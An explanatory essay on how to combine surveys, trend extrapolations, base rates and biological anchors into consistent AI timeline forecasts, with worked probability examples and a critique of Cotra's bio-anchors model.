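# Combining weak and varied evidence into AI timeline forecasts

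## What is being combined and why it is hard

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, with a probability for each future year. The milestone can be as narrow as an AI that replaces all of a company's programmers, or as broad as transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories have plans that depend on the date, but no theory of intelligence predicts it. Forecasters instead use several kinds of evidence that are only loosely related to the date: the amount of computation a brain does, the speed at which AI systems have been improving, the record of earlier research, and the guesses of people in the field. They have to turn this evidence into a single set of probabilities without counting anything twice.

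### Reading a timeline

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances that a milestone will have arrived by the end of each year:

| 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2045 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 32% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

An event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2036, so the probabilities can't fall over time. The curve they form is a cumulative distribution. Its median is the year in which it reaches 50%, here 2036. The 10th percentile is 2028 and the 90th is 2070, which leaves a 10% chance that the milestone comes after 2070 or never. The chance that it comes within any stretch of years is the curve's rise over those years. This curve climbs fastest in 2031 and 2032, which together have a 12% chance. The most likely single years therefore come well before the median, as they often do when a forecast has a long late tail.

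A curve need not climb to 100%, and headline medians sometimes hide this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a good example. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in what year if so. The median expert answered 80%, and 2050 for the year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Those years all assume that the event happens this century. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the plain even-odds year falls around 2057. (This is rough, since it treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all.)

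Few people write down a whole probability curve. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large recurring survey of AI researchers, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then fits a continuous curve to each response and aggregates the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps take judgment. Fitting can produce probabilities that the forecaster never stated. For example, Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who has written at length on AI risk, gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. When the research group Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of the early 2020s, it fitted a curve to the last two points and read off a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch AI warned readers that the curve would miss important parts of what Karnofsky believed.

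### Where the evidence comes from

An *anchor* is a known quantity that a forecaster uses to estimate what a milestone requires. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model. It starts from the computation that nature needed to produce general intelligence, such as the amount one brain performs over a lifetime or the amount evolution performed to produce the brain. It then projects hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when a developer could afford to train a system with that much computation. The estimates of the requirement range from about 10^24 to about 10^52 operations, so the model's median of 2052 depends heavily on how Cotra weighted them.

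A *bound* says only that a quantity lies above or below some value. Once engineers can cheaply simulate a whole human brain, general machine intelligence exists, even if other approaches have failed. Epoch AI therefore suggests, with reservations, treating one model of brain emulation (median 2064) as an upper bound on its arrival date. One reservation is that success elsewhere in AI would weaken the incentive to emulate brains.

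*Trend extrapolation* extends a measured series until it crosses a threshold. For example, the evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the time horizon was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, and 3 hours 6 minutes after METR added a new Anthropic model on May 8. Forecasters must also decide what time horizon amounts to the milestone, which is harder than estimating the growth rate.

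*Base rates* measure how often similar things happen, without using the details of AI. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next attempt, after n failures and no successes, at 1/(n + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2025 as a failed attempt at human-level AI gives 70 failures, and so a 1/72 (1.4%) chance of success in 2026. The rule also implies that the first attempt, in 1956, had a 50% chance of success, which nobody should accept. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model generalises the rule to allow a more sensible starting probability and to define an attempt as a quantity of research instead of a calendar year. Epoch AI records its result as an 11% chance by 2050, with a median after 2100.

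The remaining evidence is people's opinions. *Surveys* collect them from many researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round of the Expert Survey, which the group has run since 2016 among people who publish at top AI venues. *Forecaster judgment* comes from individuals, from small teams such as Samotsvety, whose members have strong records in forecasting contests, or from crowds on platforms such as Metaculus. In Epoch AI's review, these judgments mostly gave earlier dates than the explicit models did, with medians of 2039 for Metaculus and 2043 for Samotsvety. Evidently the forecasters were using something that was missing from the models, though Epoch could not establish what.

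### Weak, mixed and overlapping

The standard way to measure what a piece of evidence is worth uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The odds before the evidence are the *prior* and the odds after it are the *posterior*. Between them stands the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

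posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the forecaster above, who gives the milestone a 20% chance by 2030, learns that an AI has finished a month-long software project unaided. The forecaster thinks such news had a 60% chance of coming by now if the milestone will be reached by 2030, and a 30% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds go from 1:4 to 2:4 and the probability from 20% to 33%. A ratio of 20 would have raised the probability to 83%. *Weak* evidence has a ratio close to 1, and it is hard to think of any single line of evidence on AI timelines that has a ratio of 20.

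Surprising evidence can still be weak. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked out from a METR report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chance of that much speed-up by then had been below 4% under even the most aggressive distribution from the group's own model, which was less than three months old. But the strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares that probability with the probability of the same reading under a rival view of AI progress. The reading could also be off, because METR's central figure for the total speed-up, from all causes, was about 2, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

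The evidence also comes in different units. Anchors are expressed in computing operations, trends in hours of work, base rates in chances per attempt, and surveys in calendar years. Forecasters can't multiply or average these until they convert each one into a probability of the same event by the same date, and every conversion adds its own assumptions.

*Dependence* is the hardest of the three to see. Two pieces of evidence are independent here if, once you know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one would not change how probable you think the other is. Suppose our forecaster, now at 33%, hears of a second item with a ratio of 2. If it is independent of the first, the odds double again and the probability reaches 50%. If it is the first item retold by another newspaper, the probability should stay at 33%. Real cases fall in between. Epoch AI's list contains both Cotra's biological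 anchors model, with a median of 2052, and her personal forecast from two years later, with a median of 2040. She derived the second from the first with updated inputs, so the two are far from independent.

Different groups of forecasters have also erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the December 2024 round of the Expert Survey, the median date for AI to solve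 an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

If these groups had been making separate mistakes, some should have overestimated the pace of progress and others underestimated it. Most underestimated it, and mostly only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, by a little. This shared direction suggests a shared cause. Todd explains the early misses by saying that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, and many of his own forecasts fell between the two possibilities. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. The record is therefore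 a reason to move the surveys' capability dates earlier and widen their ranges, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts of economic change.

### The spread at the end of 2026

Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project on November 10, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

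Other sources give much later dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report from early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that forecasts from prediction markets and computation-based models centred on the 2030s. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI had fallen from 50 years to five, counting from 2025. For researchers' views, they cite the 2023 Expert Survey, in which 2,778 respondents gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. AI Impacts defines this as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than people. The results of the 2024 round have since been published under a title that describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", so 2047 probably no longer reflects what researchers think.

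| Source | When | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a slowdown |
| Markets and computation-based models, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI, under several definitions | 2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
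| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Expert Survey, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Expert Survey, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The gap is narrower in one respect than the medians suggest. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so they considered very early arrival unlikely but not absurd. Even so, it makes no sense to average this column, and anyone who wants a single forecast from it has to settle four questions.

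These are clearly not all the same event. A company could prefer AI researchers to human ones years before machines can do every job more cheaply. In the same survey, the forecasts for the two milestones were 69 years apart, partly because of how the questions were worded. But differing definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

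Some lines of evidence are rival guesses at the same quantity, and averaging them may be right. Others cover different parts of a single forecast. The brain emulation model, for example, has separate dates for sufficient hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives with the last of the four, so averaging those dates would be a mistake.

Surveys, markets and computation-based models do not seem fully independent, although Sarma and colleagues describe them that way and find it encouraging that all three have moved to earlier dates. People who forecast on Metaculus can read the computation-based models, and researchers who answer surveys see the same benchmark results as everyone else. Epoch AI itself acknowledges that judgment-based forecasts may take the models as inputs.

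Epoch AI's staff weighted the forecasts in their review by how much they trusted each one. The averaged forecast had a median of 2089 for the explicit models and 2045 for the human judgments, using two different averaging formulas. The staff found that, particularly for the models, the result depended on the weights and even more on the choice of formula.

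## Making every line of evidence speak about the same event

To combine timelines, a forecaster first chooses one milestone and defines it precisely enough that two people looking at the same AI system would agree on whether it qualifies. The forecaster then converts each source into a forecast of that milestone or leaves the source out.

The term "AGI" is too loose to identify a single event. Sarma and colleagues list eight current definitions of AGI or something close to it. One requires AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Under another, researchers score an AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 57%. Even the same label can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues' list includes "high-level machine intelligence" as defined in an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which is AI that does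 *most* professions as well as a *typical* person. The survey behind the 2047 median used the same label for AI that does *every* task *better and more cheaply* than people, so comparing dates from the two surveys requires checking the questions in each.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often conflate. A capability *exists* when the first system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. *Deployment* comes when companies have built the capability into widely used products and workflows. *Transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security on a large scale. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. One expert's "AGI by 2030" and another's "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right if the effects take fifteen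 years to arrive.

Fifteen years would not be unusual. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades later. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The delay therefore needs a probability distribution of its own. If B is a later stage than A, then

P(B by year T) = sum over years s of P(A arrives in year s) × P(B follows within T − s years)

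The forecaster from the previous section gave a milestone a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2036. Suppose those probabilities are for the capability itself, and that large effects on employment will follow either four or ten years later, with equal probability. For the effects to arrive by 2040, the capability must exist by 2036 in the first case and by 2030 in the second. The chance of those effects by 2040 is the average of 50% and 20%, or 35%.

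The same formula links one capability to another and shows which link each piece of evidence affects. Lifland and colleagues forecast both a superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that their main new evidence, METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come after AI research is automated, for example because data is hard to collect in other fields. Suppose the report raises someone's probability of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 from 30% to 60%. It gives them no reason to change their probability that TED-AI would then follow within a year. If that probability is 40%, their probability of reaching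 TED-AI this way rises from 12% to 24%. If it is 5%, the increase is from 1.5% to 3%.

### What the researchers' survey asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the survey that produced the 2047 date. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering them $50 to take part. They had 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They found no sign that differences in who responded affected the results much, though respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest.

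The team fitted a gamma curve, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A separate group was asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

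These two forecasts make little sense together. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and full automation should come at about the same time or sooner. Yet respondents put it more than sixty years later in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The occupation group had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had tried to name one of the last that machines would take over. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when AI would be adopted, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

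Sarma and colleagues make that last mistake themselves when they write that full automation requires economic deployment. Under the survey's wording, both dates belong to the capability stage. A forecaster who follows that wording has two estimates for nearly the same event, and they are far apart. A gamma curve fitted to the published figures for full automation gives a probability of about 16% by 2047, compared with 50% for the other question. A plain average would be 33%. Most people who cite this survey use only the 50%, which amounts to deciding that the full automation question misled its respondents.

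Shifts between survey waves are easier to judge as probabilities too. Between 2022 and 2023 the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164. The second move sounds much bigger. But gamma curves through each wave's 10% and 50% points give these rough chances by 2047:

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
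|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 35% | 50% |
| Full automation of labour | 9% | 16% |

The probability of full automation rose by 7 percentage points, and that of high-level machine intelligence rose by 15. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small change in probability moves the median by decades.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents saw *fixed probabilities* and said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half saw *fixed years* and gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the median wait was 17 years (2040) in the first group and 34 years (2057) in the second. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

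Comparisons between surveys should therefore use the same form of question where possible. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports the results of Müller and Bostrom's survey, which asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Their median was 2040, the same date the fixed-probability group gave a decade later. The later group was dating a much harder milestone, so researchers had probably become more optimistic about progress even though the dates match.

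Small changes in a threshold can matter as much. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that people do for pay. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance of reaching 99% within 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

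### What the expert panel asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The headline answer to its 2026 question about AGI was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives before then, 2050 as the year. The Institute's definition of AGI requires the AI to be commercially available and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Panelists forecast the year in which most of them will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

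| Source | What the AI must do | Physical work | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, machine intelligence | Every task better than people | Included | Below human cost | No major disruption to science |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation | Every occupation better than people | Included | Below human cost | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Beat 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks, as most panelists see it | Excluded | Up to five times human cost | Happens before 2100 |
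| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Excluded | None stated | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Comparing the definitions allows a check that needs no model. If reaching one milestone implies reaching another, a consistent forecaster must give the easier one at least as high a probability by every date. An AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people would easily meet the panel's technical criteria for AGI. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave that harder milestone a 50% chance by 2047, which implies that AGI should have more than a 50% chance by then. The panel's experts, answering two and a half years later, gave AGI only about 40% by 2050 once their forecast allows for the chance that it doesn't come this century. The definitions can't explain this gap, because the panel's easier milestone should have received the higher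 probability. The wait for general agreement might explain some of it, and the rest presumably comes from who answered and how the institute worded the question.

Another of the panel's questions, which uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, comes closer to transformative AI. On this scale, electricity is a level 8 technology, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. In spring 2026 the experts gave AI, on average, a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. If "transformative" means roughly level 9 or above, they gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2040. The same experts gave agreed-upon AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Averages run higher than medians when a few people give very high answers, which may account for part of the difference. It is also quite possible for AI to transform society without beating strong professionals in every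 office job.

One of the panel's early results needed a more basic correction. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities, and the institute changed its wording. Someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even though they see no chance that most panelists will choose it. No formula can convert the average share into a probability of rapid progress without further information.

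### Checking whether a milestone has already arrived

Some older forecasts are for a milestone that AI has since reached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites two forecasts of when AI would match the best human forecasters. Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Silver's estimate was much too long. It is still unclear how well the same systems do on other kinds of question, such as what would happen if one party won an election.

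In forecasts about AI and mathematics, a lot can depend on a few words in the definition. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) used a looser definition, in which AI either solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assists in solving one. The median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave it 30% or less. A proof that an AI found under a mathematician's guidance would meet the panel's definition but might not meet the survey's under a strict reading.

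Survey respondents also expected that in 22 years AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of top journals, including choosing which theorems to prove. A single famous proof would not meet that standard. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about whether a robot can wire a new house, which respondents expected in 17 years.

When a milestone arrives, its date bears on the other forecasts the same people made. In 2023 researchers expected AI to solve the unsolved mathematics problem in 27 years and to reach high-level machine intelligence in 24. If AI solves the problem decades sooner, a forecaster could conclude that high-level machine intelligence is also much closer than researchers thought, or that mathematics is an unusually easy part of intelligence to automate. The survey answers can't show which conclusion is right, because respondents were never asked how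 they would revise one date if the other turned out wrong. Conditional questions would help. METR (2025) tried some with the Forecasting Research Institute, in a pilot where 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted faster AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions.

### Drawing a curve through the percentiles

Sources that forecast the same milestone often report different percentiles for its arrival date. The 2023 survey gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which are 4 and 24 years after the survey. To get a probability for 2030, the forecaster has to fit a curve to those two points.

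A *log-normal* curve treats the logarithm of the wait as normally distributed. It is symmetric on that scale, so the wait grows by the same factor between 50% and 90% as between 10% and 50%. That factor is 24/4 = 6, so the 90% point comes after 24 × 6 = 144 years, in 2167. A gamma curve has a thinner tail and reaches 90% after 77 years. Its parameters need a numerical fit, which here gives a shape of about 1.07 and a scale of about 31.5 years.

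| Curve | By 2030 | By 2047 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 17% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 2100 |
| Log-normal | 19% | 50% | 69% | 80% | 2167 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a decision that depends on 2030, but it shifts the 90% point by 67 years. The respondents' two numbers give no reason to prefer either curve.

A third percentile can help in choosing a curve. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2022, 2040 and 2075 for 10%, 50% and 90%. A log-normal curve fitted only to the first two, with time counted from 2013, puts the 90% point in 2094, while a gamma curve fitted the same way puts it in about 2074. The gamma curve is almost exactly right, but the three years are medians of separate answers, and one old survey is a weak test. The comparison also doesn't test the last 10% of either curve.

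Both curves eventually rise to 100%, which is wrong for anyone who thinks the milestone may never arrive. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as a wait of 100 million years. It is cleaner to ask separately for the chance that the milestone ever arrives, as in the expert panel's AGI question, and fit the curve only to the dates.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The last conversion adjusts for a forecast's assumptions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed no such slowdown. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. To estimate when the milestone will actually arrive, a reader has to adjust those dates for a possible slowdown.

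Suppose a source gives a 60% chance by 2030 without a slowdown. The forecaster thinks the chance would be 20% with one, and that a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening. Then

P(by 2030) = 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 45% + 5% = 50%

If the chance of a slowdown were 50%, the answer would be 40%. All three inputs must use the same meaning of "slowdown", because a one-month delay to a release and a two-year international pause would have very different effects on the 20%.

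When the forecast is a whole distribution, the equivalent is to add a random delay to each possible arrival date. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (2026), did this with forecasts from the Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters. Their pooled forecast was a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or imposed, would delay TED-AI by at least a year. The average delay was about eight months. Adding these delays to the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues made their median dates seven to nine months later.

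Oscar's calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether AI would otherwise come early or late, but Oscar doubts this. Late arrival gives governments more time to legislate, but early arrival is more alarming. Among the Swift forecasters, those with the shortest timelines tended to give lower chances of the US government imposing a delay.

The example above shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in 60% of possible futures (the fast ones) AI will reach the milestone by 2030 if nobody intervenes, and that a slowdown, if one happens, has a two-thirds chance of preventing this. If slowdowns happen in 25% of both fast and slow futures, the chance of the milestone by 2030 is 50%, as before. If they happen in 35% of fast futures and 10% of slow ones, the overall chance of a slowdown is still 25%, but the chance of the milestone by 2030 falls to 46%. If they happen in 15% of fast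 futures and 40% of slow ones, it rises to 54%.

The dependence also changes what "without a slowdown" means. In the case where slowdowns happen mostly when AI is progressing fast, the chance of the milestone by 2030 is 60% *if nobody could intervene* but only 52% *given that nobody does*, because the absence of a slowdown suggests that AI was progressing slowly. The simple formula requires the 52% figure, but a model of how fast AI could technically advance gives the 60% figure.

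## Turning anchors and bounds into probabilities

To turn an anchor into a date, a forecaster must also estimate when developers will be able to afford that much computation. Cotra (2020) does this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Her median of 2052 now looks late, but she explained her inputs in enough detail for later researchers to work out which ones were wrong.

### From biology to computation

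Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Her lowest estimate starts with the number of operations a human brain performs before a person reaches full productivity. At perhaps 10^15 operations a second for about 10^9 seconds (32 years), that comes to 10^24. She multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" by her own account, mainly because AI systems need far more examples than people do.

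Her highest estimate covers the whole evolution of animals with neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10^4 operations a second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 operations.

The estimates she trusted most use the brain's speed and ignore its lifetime total. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 operations for each second of experience, ten times as many as a brain. Then

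training operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the size of the model. The length of an example, which Cotra calls the *effective horizon length*, is roughly how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. If it is 32 seconds, 10^31 operations are enough for about 3 × 10^13 examples. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to several years plausible and called this range her biggest source of uncertainty, so she made three versions of the estimate. In another anchor, the examples are still long but the model has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome.

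| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

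Cotra set the weights by judgment, starting with the estimate that requires the most compute. She gave a 90% chance that the amount in the evolution estimate or less would be enough, then an 80% chance for the amount in the long-example network estimate. She could see how someone else might put that 80% closer to a third. Adding up her weights from the lowest estimate gives 35% before the medium-length network and 65% once it is included, so her median requirement is around 10^34 FLOP.

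### From computation to years

What a developer can afford is the budget multiplied by the operations that each dollar buys. Better algorithms reduce the requirement, which has the same effect as buying more operations. Forecasters therefore often multiply all three trends together and speak of growth in *effective compute*. If that growth is steady,

years to wait = log(requirement ÷ computation used today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

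The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 operations. A retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reports that Cotra's inputs implied growth of 3.6 times a year, while the actual figure was 10.7. The formula gives these dates:

| Requirement | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 (short examples) | 2034 | 2028 |
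| 3 × 10^34 (medium) | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10^38 (long) | 2047 | 2035 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

Tripling the requirement delays any of these dates by less than a year. Tripling the growth rate brings the medium date forward by ten years, because the extra growth compounds. Cotra's median was later than 2041, partly because spending, hardware and algorithms all eventually level off in her model, which this simple formula leaves out.

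Cotra had focused mostly on the requirement. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices turned out quite close. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers can't directly optimise the computation needed for something nobody has built. But later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

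She also published alternative inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the resulting chances of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with her conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with her aggressive ones. Each run still treats trends such as algorithmic progress as known, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this made the model overconfident. With the table's figures, for example, someone certain of 3.6 gives no chance that the medium requirement will be affordable by 2035, while someone who thinks 3.6 and 10.7 equally likely gives it 50%.

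### One model with three medians

A comparison by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much these inputs matter within a single model. In May 2023 Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model, which resembles Cotra's but estimates the requirement from measured relationships between an AI system's computation and its performance. 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had forecast some of the same inputs in a 2022 tournament. Hadshar put their forecasts into Epoch AI's model without changing anything else.

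| | Epoch AI's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Largest training run at the start | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Median | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

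Growth in spending accounted for most of the 29-year gap, closely followed by progress in algorithms. Some tournament forecasters had argued that the cost of the largest training runs was stuck at around $10 million. The size of the data centres built since then makes the forecasters' spending figures look much too low.

The figures for algorithms have a different problem. The tournament asked how fast efficiency would improve at image classification, the same easy task that misled Cotra. Some participants may have answered that question sensibly, but Hadshar mistakenly used their answers as forecasts of algorithmic progress in general. Hadshar also had to compare Epoch AI's 80% ranges with ranges built from the forecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles.

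Running someone's inputs through a model doesn't reveal what that person believes. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave transformative AI a 53% chance by 2070. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. The corresponding figures for the experts were 65% and 16%. The direct question defined transformative AI by its economic effect, as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, so some respondents may have expected the capability long before the growth. Others presumably didn't believe the model. In either case, 2065 is not the superforecasters' timeline, and averaging it in as theirs would be a mistake.

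### Whether brains are informative at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, rejected Cotra's method altogether in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a count for one gives no useful information about the other. In his view, the arrival of advanced AI depends on whether anyone knows how to build it. An engineer could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and a better estimate of birds' energy use would not have helped predict that.

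*Biological Anchors*, an earlier post on the same blog, includes one of his examples, about the game of Go. If better algorithms only halve the computation required every two or three years, then researchers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals a decade later, with 8 to 16 times as much computation. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks.

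Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation where Cotra wrote her report, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of her method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he still finds it useful because an estimate can limit the answer without pinpointing it. The evolution anchor is the clearest case, since someone can think engineers could manage with less computation than evolution used without believing they will repeat evolution. Cotra points out that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, was trained with less computation than, by her estimate, all animal brains perform in one second. Nothing kept evolution's population sizes economical, and its tests of fitness were very noisy. She found it hard to see how anyone could defend a 50% chance that more than 10^41 operations would be needed.

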